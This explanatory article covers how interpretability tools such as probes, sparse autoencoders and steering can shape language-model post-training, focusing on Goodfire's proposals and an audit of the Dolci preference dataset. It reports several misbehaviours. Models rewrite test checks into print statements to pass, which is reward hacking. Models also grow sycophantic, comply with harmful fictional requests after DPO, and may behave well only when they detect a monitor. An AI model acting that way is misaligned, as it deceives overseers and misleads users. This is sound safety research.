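# Using a language model's internals to steer its post-training

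## What does it mean to use a model's internals in post-training?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions, about Germany and Italy. Post-training is all the further training that the base model receives. Developers use it to shape the model's behavior, for example by training it to answer questions, refuse some requests, reason at length or write code that runs.

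In nearly all post-training, developers judge a model by its outputs. They give it good answers to copy, mark one answer as better than another, or run its code and count the tests it passes. The computations that produced the answer don't affect the score. Interpretability researchers study these computations and have built tools to read and edit some of them, and a growing body of work uses these tools in training. Supporters hope to control what a model learns when examples and scores leave that open, while critics fear that such training will make the tools unreliable as an independent check on the finished model.

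### How post-training changes a model

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training also needs a loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient update moves all the parameters a small step the other way:

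$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every operation that produced it. The update depends on each of these operations, because the gradient includes how the operation's output would respond to small changes in its input. A number calculated separately, such as a count of passed tests, can make an update larger or smaller, but backpropagation does not go through the calculation that produced it.

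Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. It uses the same loss as the original training, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually leave the user's prompt out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers, not questions. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million examples at this stage. Each update makes particular tokens more likely, and the model sees no examples marked as bad.

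Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, one marked better. The older route first fits a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a score, and then trains the main model to score well. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. It measures how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$:

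$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The model in training gives the answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss then compares the chosen answer $y_c$ with the rejected answer $y_r$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the model moves probability from the rejected answer towards the chosen one, and pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall even when both become less likely. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling further, which may raise the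 probability of answers that appear in no pair.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scorer marks them. The scorer may be a reward model, or a program that checks a sum or runs tests. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, as *WildTrace* (2026) explains, does without the extra network that an older method needed to judge answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, the advantage

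$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Developers often also penalize the model for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publicly documents the whole sequence. Its reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, and improve at each stage. Newer recipes vary more. For several 2026 models, developers used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as coding and mathematics, then trained one final model to take over their skills. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3.

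Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, think the more important division is between learning from supplied text and learning from text the model has just produced. Supplied answers can show a model behaviour it would almost never reach alone, but they may fail to correct mistakes that arise only when the model continues from its own earlier words. This division also affects any tool that reads internals, because on supplied text the tool measures how the model processes an answer it didn't write.

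### Why the training data leave the lesson open

Suppose that in every training example, a user states a belief and asks whether it is right, and it always is. For example, one user thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the training answer is yes. A model could reproduce all the answers by following either the rule "say whether the belief is true" or the rule "agree with the user", and the loss would be the same. If a new user then says the capital is Sydney, a model that learned the first rule corrects the mistake, while a model that learned the second agrees with it. Testing on more examples from the same source would not have exposed the difference, because the users there are also right.

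Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for any training procedure that can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Such models behaved very differently outside the training domain, in cases ranging from medical imaging to language processing. This can happen because the objective measures error only on data like the training data, so it doesn't determine how a model performs on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that a feature that predicted the right answer in training can become irrelevant or misleading on new data.

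Something close to the Canberra example happened to Olmo 3. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed up through reinforcement learning. In about half of the preference pairs, one answer came from a strong model and the other from a much weaker model. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better. Training on only the strong-against-weak pairs produced more sycophancy than training on only the judged pairs. This would be expected if DPO reinforces whatever differs between the two answers in a pair, since a strong model's answers differ from a weak model's in many ways.

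Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put the problem into a formula. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $c_i$ scores how far an answer $y$ expresses concept $i$, the ideal end point of training is

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x, y) + K(x)$$

where $K$ depends only on the prompt. The sum runs over every concept that the reward happens to track, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. The tidy addition assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which real ones often are not, but the formula makes the aim clear: find the unwanted terms and take them out.

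One of the two kinds of unintended lesson that come up throughout this literature is emergent misalignment, bad behaviour that appears broadly, though unevenly, after training on a narrow kind of bad example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Training on the same code had no similar effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code.

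Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models edit the function that tested their solutions to programming problems. Both models learned to replace the function's checks with print statements, so the test always passed.

### Tools for reading and editing activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. We write $h$ for one such list. Many concepts seem to have a direction, a vector $v$ in the same space as $h$, such that the further $h$ lies along $v$, the more strongly the concept is present.

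Finding a direction can be simple. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed, as nearly as they could manage, only in whether they expressed the idea of an illegitimate shortcut. None of the sentences concerned programming. For 60 pairs they recorded the activations at the last token, in layers somewhat past the middle of the network, and averaged the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

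On the other 20 pairs, the shortcut sentence scored higher along $d$ every time.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. It usually computes a weighted sum, $v \cdot h + b$, with weights learned from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has the value $\text{ReLU}(v \cdot h + b)$, the same kind of weighted sum with negative results set to zero. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names the feature, for example "computer networks". Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, treat both probes and features as functions that turn activations into one number.

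Steering adds a direction to the activations, to make a concept stronger or, with a negative $\varepsilon$, weaker:

$$h' = h + \varepsilon v$$

Ablation removes the direction by projecting it out:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Li and colleagues derive both steering and ablation from the score $v \cdot h$. Steering moves $h$ along $v$, the direction that raises the score fastest for a small step of fixed length. Ablation projects $h$ so that the score becomes zero, using the smallest change that does so. If $v = (3, 4)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, the score is 35. Steering with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ adds $0.5v$ to $h$, which gives $(6.5, 7)$ and a score of 47.5. Ablation gives $(0.8, -0.6)$ and a score of 0, and it preserves the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$. Researchers also use "ablation" to mean switching off a single feature or deleting a set of parameters.

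An accurate probe shows that a model's internals contain some information, but the model may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore judge a concept by changing it and measuring how much the output changes. A direction that barely affects the output when changed is unlikely to be very useful for steering training.

### Where internals can enter training

Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) lists several ways to use internals: adding a function of them to the loss, adding a probe's score to the reward, and altering the activations during training. A developer can also retrain the interpretability tool at intervals during any of these. Bhalla and colleagues also count using internals to choose training data, and other researchers control which parameters a training example may change. The methods differ most in whether gradients flow through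 the interpretability tool. When they do, each update contains exact information about how to change the tool's reading.

**Choosing data.** Before training, the developer scores the data with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, then removes or downweights whatever would teach the model an unwanted concept. The developer can do this for whole examples, passages or single tokens. No gradient flows through the probe or autoencoder, because the scoring ends before training starts.

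**Altering the forward pass.** During training, the developer steers or ablates inside the forward pass, the computation from input to output, so that the model learns with a concept strengthened or absent. Gradients flow through the edit, but the loss contains no concept score for training to reduce. Steering adds a constant, $\varepsilon v$, so the gradient passes through the addition unchanged. Ablation removes the gradient's component along $v$, so earlier layers get no signal through that point to strengthen or weaken the direction. Training can still find a way around the edit, though Nanda expects this mainly when the model cannot fit the data otherwise. Inoculation prompting works on a similar principle without directly editing the activations. The developer requests the unwanted trait in the training prompts and leaves out the request when the model is used.

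**Adding a loss term.** The developer adds the tool's score to the ordinary loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(v \cdot h + b)$$

This is the only case where gradients flow through the tool's score and are meant to lower it. For a linear probe, the gradient of the added term with respect to $h$ is $\lambda v$, so the update pushes the activations directly against the probe's direction. The score can fall because the model has stopped representing the concept or because it now represents the concept somewhere the probe does not measure, and the loss is equally low in both cases.

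**Setting the reward.** In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a concept score $s$ from the reward, $r' = r - \lambda s$, or add it to encourage the concept. The score enters as a number and no gradient flows through the tool, so the model has to produce a low-scoring answer by chance before training can reinforce it. As comes up in the discussion under Nanda's essay, an ordinary reward model is already more or less a probe, because it applies a linear layer to the final internal state. If the tool reads activations from the model in training, repeated updates can gradually favour internal states that score low. If it reads them from a frozen copy that is given the finished answer, only a change in the text can change the score.

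**Masking gradients.** In gradient routing the developer chooses which parameters each training example may change, and multiplies the rest of the gradient by zero:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

The mask $m$ holds a 0 or a 1 for each parameter, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A label on the example usually sets the mask. An interpretability tool could also set it, but the tool's output would be treated as a constant, so no gradient would flow back through it.

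## What do practitioners hope to gain from it?

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, has the most ambitious plans for using internals in training. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. OpenAI's own testers had said before release that the model felt off, but the company grasped the problem only when users reported it. Ho argued that better tools might have let OpenAI trace the testers' vague complaint to a change inside the model.

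Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, applied the idea to training in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. McGrath compares this to open-loop control, in which a controller acts without measuring the result. A heater on a timer works this way, while a thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and responding to it. McGrath wants developers to see what a model is about to learn from each example and change that before the model learns it. Goodfire calls this programme intentional design.

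McGrath wants to give developers options between the two they have today, which are accepting whatever computation produces the right outputs and writing the program themselves. He expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, because a model has formed most of its concepts by then and the tools have more of them to use.

### Splitting an update by feature

McGrath's example is a text with basic arithmetic written in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate. He uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to separate these two effects.

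Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at token $t$. Moving the activations along $-g_t$ lowers the loss, so this is roughly the way training pushes them. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and value $a_{i,t}$ at that token, its score over a text of $T$ tokens is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,\big(v_i \cdot (-g_t)\big)$$

McGrath describes the inner product with the gradient itself. The minus sign here makes a positive score mean that training pushes the feature up.

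This example uses the sentence "Seven and five be twelve, matey" and covers only the two positions where the model predicts "twelve" and "matey". The features and numbers in the table are invented. Each product is the inner product times the feature's value.

| Feature | Predicting "twelve" | Predicting "matey" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Pirate speech | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 1.55 |
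| Encouraging tone | 0.0 × 1 = 0.0 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.20 |

On these numbers, the sentence teaches the model more pirate speech than arithmetic, plus a little unintended cheerfulness. McGrath found similar side effects in his real decomposition, where the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

The formula gives a feature with value zero a score of zero even if the gradient points straight along its direction, so the method can miss a concept that the text would newly bring into use. The scores also describe a change to activations, while training changes parameters. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says researchers need much better ways to interpret gradients.

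### What a comment or a constitution could do

A user's comment such as "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" contains far more information than a preference pair, and most of it is lost if developers have to turn it into a score. Because features have plain-language labels, a language model could match the comment to the features for pirate speech and leave those for arithmetic alone. Training on examples of pirate speech would then not teach the model to talk that way, and might even teach it to avoid doing so.

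McGrath grants that developers could solve this toy problem in other ways, such as running DPO on pirate and plain solutions to the same sums, or generating new solutions in plain English. But his approach would need no extra data and could make a different choice for every example.

Nobody could read every gradient in a training run, so Goodfire would have a language model do it, guided by a constitution, a written statement of how the trained model should behave. Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI, uses such a document to criticise and compare answers, then trains the model on the results in the usual way. In McGrath's proposal, the document would govern what the model may learn from each example. He gives a case in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a podcast interview with him and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer. If the constitution says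 the trained model should be truth-seeking, the watching model can infer that the preference data shouldn't teach sycophancy. In the Canberra example, where telling the truth and agreeing with the user fit the data equally well, the constitution would specify which of the two the model should learn.

The instruction may be harder to carry out than to identify. Sycophancy almost certainly depends on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want. McGrath points out that a model needs the same ability to guess what a user is asking for. Suppressing it everywhere would make the model much less useful. Training would have to change only the circuit that uses theory of mind for flattery, and researchers are only beginning to understand circuits.

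Having a second model read every update takes extra compute, and in some versions a lot of it. McGrath hopes faster learning will make up for this. If one example could teach what now takes 100, a developer could use 100 times as much compute per example without using more overall. The figure is hypothetical, and he hasn't measured how much faster the learning would be.

### Goals that outputs cannot settle

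Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that some goals may be much easier to specify through a model's internals than through its outputs. His examples are whether the model acted for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was training or watching it.

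A reliable reading of models' internals would let practitioners distinguish, during training, between models that behave the same way for different reasons. For example, two models might decline to tamper with a test, one because it has learned not to cheat and the other because it has detected a monitor. A reward based on outputs treats them the same because their outputs are identical, and the difference may first appear when the second model detects no monitor.

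Nanda adds that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept proxies based on a model's outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to rule out proxies based on its internals before anyone has measured the effects, including whether training on internals damages auditing, as critics fear.

But if developers can't tell the two models in Nanda's examples apart by their outputs, they can't use outputs to confirm that the training worked either, and Nanda says there is no lie detector that he trusts. Factual errors are easier to check. When Goodfire used a probe's readings as a reward to reduce hallucinations, its researchers could verify the model's claims with a second model that searched the web. For now, Goodfire is leaving alone the goals for which internals would add the most, such as making a model less deceptive. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he would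 not currently recommend using such techniques for that, and that Goodfire works mainly on problems where the stakes are low and it can measure results carefully.

### Not fighting backprop

The obvious way to learn the arithmetic without the pirate speech is to project the pirate direction out of the gradient, just as ablation projects a direction out of the activations. McGrath says this works very poorly. Because backpropagation runs from the output backwards, a projection after layer 15 of a 30-layer model changes only what the first 15 layers receive. The later layers still get the full gradient and can learn to produce pirate words themselves. The earlier layers can also come to express the concept along some other direction. As long as the model gives "matey" a low probability, every new pirate text produces a high loss and another push towards pirate speech. (Ablation in the forward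 pass goes further than this projection, because it also removes the direction from what the later layers read.)

Goodfire's rule is "don't fight backprop". The developer changes the training setup so that the loss no longer favours an unwanted update, rather than blocking the update. McGrath's main example is inoculation prompting. If the prompt already asks for pirate speech, the model gives "matey" a higher probability, so training has less to correct by making the model talk like a pirate in general. Balsam puts preventative steering in the same group. He corrected an interviewer who described intentional design as blocking unwanted updates, saying that the aim is to reshape the loss so that the gradient stops pointing towards the unwanted trait.

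Neither method is closed-loop by itself. McGrath notes that adding a fixed inoculation prompt about reward hacking to every example doesn't help with the examples that teach something else. He wants to combine this kind of control with the feature scores, which would show which control each example needs.

Nanda argues that whether an intervention works depends on what else the model could learn, because gradient descent generally finds the easiest way to do well on the task. If the model can do well only by getting around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model could also do well by learning something acceptable, getting around the intervention only has to be harder than learning that. Nanda says this seemed to work to some extent in concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen concepts from the activations during training.

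By this reasoning, sycophancy in the Canberra example is a fairly easy target. Telling the truth fits every training answer, so learning that rule doesn't raise the training loss, and an intervention only has to outweigh whatever made the model favor agreement. The pirate text is harder because learning arithmetic doesn't help a model predict "matey". If the developer only keeps the model from learning pirate speech, the loss on those words stays high. The developer then has to supply the pirate speech another way during training, such as with a prompt or a steering vector, or leave those words out of the loss.

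It is also unclear how much the rule distinguishes Goodfire's plan from the approach critics fear most, in which training penalises a detector's reading until the detector stops working. In the LessWrong forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a reader accepts that choosing among the parts of a gradient is structurally different, but does not know whether the difference matters.

### How much of the programme exists

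In his essay, McGrath splits the learning signal from one text into labelled features, but he reports no experiment in which a model learned arithmetic from pirate texts and kept its ordinary way of speaking. He says there are algorithms for selecting which features a model learns, but he doesn't describe one. He names work that inspired Goodfire's methods, including preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing. The case for his programme depends largely on how well such methods perform.

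By his account, Goodfire's techniques in early 2026 could shape relatively simple behaviours. They mostly made a model learn selectively or unlearn something, sped up generalisation, or rewired small circuits. The constitution that supervises every update is a prediction, as is the long-term goal of specifying any complex behaviour and having training reliably produce or remove it.

McGrath acknowledges several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders treat each concept as a separate direction, but models often arrange related concepts in curved shapes. The days of the week lie roughly on a circle. Adjusting the feature for Monday does nothing for Tuesday, so a developer who wants to change how a model handles days of the week would have to change the whole circle. Features can also change meaning during training, so a label that was right at the start may be wrong later. In reinforcement learning,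 the model samples long answers at random, so there is an enormous space of possible answers to interpret and no gradient through the sampling step. Nobody yet knows how the techniques' effectiveness changes as models grow.

By the time of The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), a later interview with Balsam, Goodfire had begun to extend feature-level control to reinforcement learning and had repeated some of its work on data at the scale of Kimi K3. But Balsam compared a model to an old codebase that researchers have become good at reading but still can't refactor. He called steering "cheating" as a solution because it proves that a mechanism matters without giving the model a better one. He also sees no plausible route to alignment that avoids shaping training. If future models keep learning after release, he argues, controlling that learning will be the only remaining way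 to influence them.

People outside Goodfire disagree about how soon any large developer could use such methods. Nanda calls them a long-term bet, because leading companies would have to change highly optimised training systems and would only do that for a major gain. A commenter under his essay thought the changes would take a few days at most. Goodfire's McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody should use the techniques to train a frontier model yet.

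Goodfire has a commercial interest in this work. On the day it published McGrath's essay, it also published *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced $150 million in new funding at a $1.25 billion valuation, presented intentional design as the first pillar of the business, and invited customers to become design partners. Goodfire's contracts start in the seven figures. It also sells a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month and markets it in *Build AI models the way you write software* as "the first platform for intentional model design".

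In November 2026, OpenAI picked Goodfire as one of four outside assessors to work inside OpenAI (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire's task is to help monitor, debug and align training runs. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*), and Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

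Some of these interests discourage reckless use. Goodfire sells monitors that read a model's internals, and Balsam points out that making models unreadable through training would destroy part of the company's product. Secrecy is a more direct problem for anyone assessing the programme. In the first interview, McGrath said Goodfire was holding back some methods for commercial reasons and so that it could retreat if they proved dangerous. Balsam later said Goodfire had published nearly all of its research.

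## Can the internals show what a dataset will teach before training starts?

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the effects of a preference dataset before training on it. They ran the chosen and rejected answers through a model that had not yet had preference training, and recorded which features differed between them. They used those differences to predict how DPO would change the model, then tested four ways to prevent unwanted changes.

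### Splitting the reward by concept

The method starts from the ideal result of post-training. Training tries to raise the expected reward $r$ while keeping the model close to its starting point. For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the trained model's. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

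The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1 over all answers, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, fixes this and changes $J$ only by a constant. What remains is another divergence, which is smallest when $\pi$ matches the rescaled denominators:

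$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, the factor is a product with one term per concept. Taking logarithms turns that product into the sum of concept terms that Bhalla and colleagues want to edit.

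Suppose a model is equally likely to give two answers that are identical except that one contains emoji, and the reward for the emoji answer is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the emoji answer by $e \approx 2.72$, so its probability rises from 50% to 73%. Subtracting the emoji score from the reward removes the gap, so the probability stays at 50%. Subtracting it twice reverses the gap, and the probability falls to 27%.

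The subtraction works this cleanly only if the score measures emoji and nothing else. Suppose the emoji answer is also clearer, which adds another 1 to the gap. Removing the emoji term should then leave a gap of 1 and a probability of 73%. But if the emoji score also responds to clear layout and comes out at 1.5, subtracting it removes half of the preference for clarity, a preference the data was right to teach, and leaves a gap of only 0.5 and a probability of 62%.

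### Four ways to explain a concept away

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of removal "explaining away", a term from probabilistic reasoning. Once one cause accounts for an observation, there is less reason to believe in another. For instance, if a user asked for emoji, the emoji in the preferred answer are no longer evidence that people in general prefer them.

Inoculation prompting works in just this way, and steering does the same through the activations. Data filtering removes the examples, or the single words, that carry the concept. Reward shaping subtracts a concept score $s$ from the reward, which in DPO means adding a term to the comparison between the chosen and rejected answers:

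$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)] + \lambda[s(y_c)-s(y_r)]\big)$$

The added term changes how strongly each pair updates the model. At the start of training both $\Delta$ values are zero, so without the term each update has a relative strength of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the chosen answer has more emoji and the added term comes to 2, the strength drops to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. If the rejected answer has more emoji, the term is $-2$ and the strength rises to 0.88. Training therefore gives less weight to pairs that reward emoji and more to pairs that reward plain text. Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ makes the term strengthen a concept instead.

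In their tests on refusals, the researchers computed all the scores once, from a frozen copy of the starting model, so training couldn't change them.

### The audit, step by step

To use any of these corrections, a developer has to know which concepts to remove. Bhalla and colleagues looked for candidates in Dolci, the open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the activations of a Llama-3.1-8B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on Dolci's example answers. The main version of their audit has five steps.

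1. For every chosen and rejected answer, measure the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active on the same texts, because a large sparse autoencoder often splits one concept among many features. This gave 814 groups.
3. Sort the pairs into topics by adding together the feature activity of the two answers. This gave 512 topics, with a median of 401 pairs each.
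4. Score each pair on each feature group. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the chosen answer's tokens but not of the rejected answer's, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the group.
5. For each topic and feature group, compare the average score inside the topic with the average elsewhere in the dataset.

The third step sorts the pairs without using which answer won. If the researchers had grouped pairs by the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, a later test for such differences would only have recovered the grouping.

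Suppose a group of ten features represents tables. If four of them are active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer, the pair scores 0.3. If the average score is 0.3 for questions about programming and 0.1 for other questions, the difference is 0.2. Subtracting the average for other questions matters because chosen answers may be longer, and a longer answer gives every feature more chances to appear. Ettinger and colleagues took steps to reduce this length bias when they built Dolci, but any remaining bias would make many unrelated concepts look preferred.

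The researchers then divide the difference by its standard error, using Welch's test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads:

$$z = \frac{\bar{u}_{\text{in}} - \bar{u}_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average score, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of pairs. If the topic in the example has 400 pairs and the standard deviation is 0.4 both inside and outside the topic, $z$ is about 10. Many pairs share a source or a template, so they aren't independent observations, and a $z$ this large is weaker evidence than it would be in most settings. Goodfire tells users of its public viewer to use $z$ to rank results, not to treat it as a literal p-value.

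The researchers also split the data in half and keep only differences with the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak on its own, because noise would pass it about half the time and there are more than 400,000 combinations of topic and feature group. The default ranking, by the smaller of the two half-sample differences, does more to keep flukes off the top of the list.

A second version of the audit selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a given group of features, then compares the chosen and rejected answers to those prompts. This lets a developer tell whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing ordinary requests for advice, which an overall count of refusals would not distinguish.

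### How well it predicted the training

Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. For the feature-based audit, the predicted differences accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For the prompt-based audit, the figure was 58%. They expected it to be lower because many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data and may be too small to change the model's answers noticeably.

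A result of 0.9 is impressive for a prediction made without any preference training, but the test was favourable because its prompts came from Dolci itself. The researchers therefore measured how the model changed on the kinds of prompt it had trained on, whereas unintended lessons often cause harm on other kinds. The audit would also not resolve the Canberra example, in which the user's belief is always true. Features for agreement and for truth would both be more active on the chosen answers, so both would appear on the list. The developer would learn that the data reward both, which is useful, but not which one the model will rely on when a user's belief is false.

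The prediction test also covered only one model, one dataset and one training method. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as future extensions. Reinforcement learning would need a different design because it has no fixed set of pairs to inspect beforehand. Goodfire also argues, plausibly, that a language model reading the dataset could only guess what training will teach, while the audit measures it. The validation didn't compare the audit with a language model reading the same pairs.

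### What Dolci teaches

The most serious finding was that in some Dolci pairs the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses, often because the prompt presents the request as fiction. In one example from Goodfire, the user describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a rogue AI character to find a dealer for an illicit substance, and the chosen answer complies. After DPO on such data, the Llama model gave harmful answers on 21.7% of safety tests, up from 15.7%.

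But DPO also made the model more willing to answer harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, raising its compliance rate on them from 88.8% to 98.8%. The data seem to have taught a general readiness to comply, so a developer who undid the whole change to reduce harmful compliance would also lose this improvement.

Other findings were things nobody would have thought to test:

- Asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model produced far more links, most of them invented. Over 100 prompts, the number of links that led nowhere rose from 37 to 412.
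- When users sent nonsensical physics theories, the model praised them more. The average rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale.
- The model became better at naming the benchmark that a description came from. It succeeded 25% of the time, up from 8%, which could make its benchmark scores less trustworthy.
- It grew more enthusiastic about a very specific genre of fan fiction, in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

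The physics result seems at odds with the finding that sycophantic agreement more than doubled during Olmo 3's DPO training. Bhalla and colleagues saw little change in Llama on a general suite of 15 sycophancy tests. But they used a different model and averaged over several kinds of flattery, which can hide a large change in one kind.

Ai2 (2026), the institute that built Dolci and Olmo, describes the safety findings on its site, but it relies on Goodfire's experiments and reports no replication of its own. It credits Goodfire with tracing part of the safety regression to individual pairs. It also points out that this was possible only because the data, intermediate models and training recipes are public. A company auditing its own data would have all of these, but an outside auditor usually wouldn't.

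In earlier work, Goodfire researchers worked backwards from a harmful behaviour that appeared during DPO of Olmo 2. They ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, then removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels and trained again. This method can start only after someone notices the behaviour, whereas the audit doesn't need a known behaviour to start from and so was able to find the fish.

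### Removing planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in Dolci so that they could test the four corrections against a known answer. A language model wrote preference pairs in which the chosen answer was, for example, gratuitously cheerful, overconfident or full of goblins. These pairs made up about 5% of the data. The researchers also rewrote about 5% of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning, because DPO struggles to teach something the starting model almost never does. In the tilt formula, starting probabilities are multiplied, so a probability near zero stays small even after a large increase.

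The poisoned model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to benchmark questions. All four corrections reduced the planted traits substantially, but filtering single words was less reliable for broad traits. Filtering works for the goblin habit because the model learns it almost entirely from the word "goblin" and neighbouring words. It is harder to filter out formality and evasiveness because they run through whole answers, in the sentence structure and in what the answer leaves out, rather than in a small set of words.

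This was a fairly easy test for the corrections. The researchers knew which trait to look for, and they built its direction from examples written by the same model that wrote the planted answers. On that model's text, the directions separated answers with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly.

### Reducing excessive formatting

Formatting was a harder case because Dolci teaches it without anyone having planted it. DPO made the model use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues corrected for one of these at a time and counted all five in the model's answers. On their scale, 0% means an element appeared as often as it did after plain DPO, and 100% means it appeared as often as it did before DPO.

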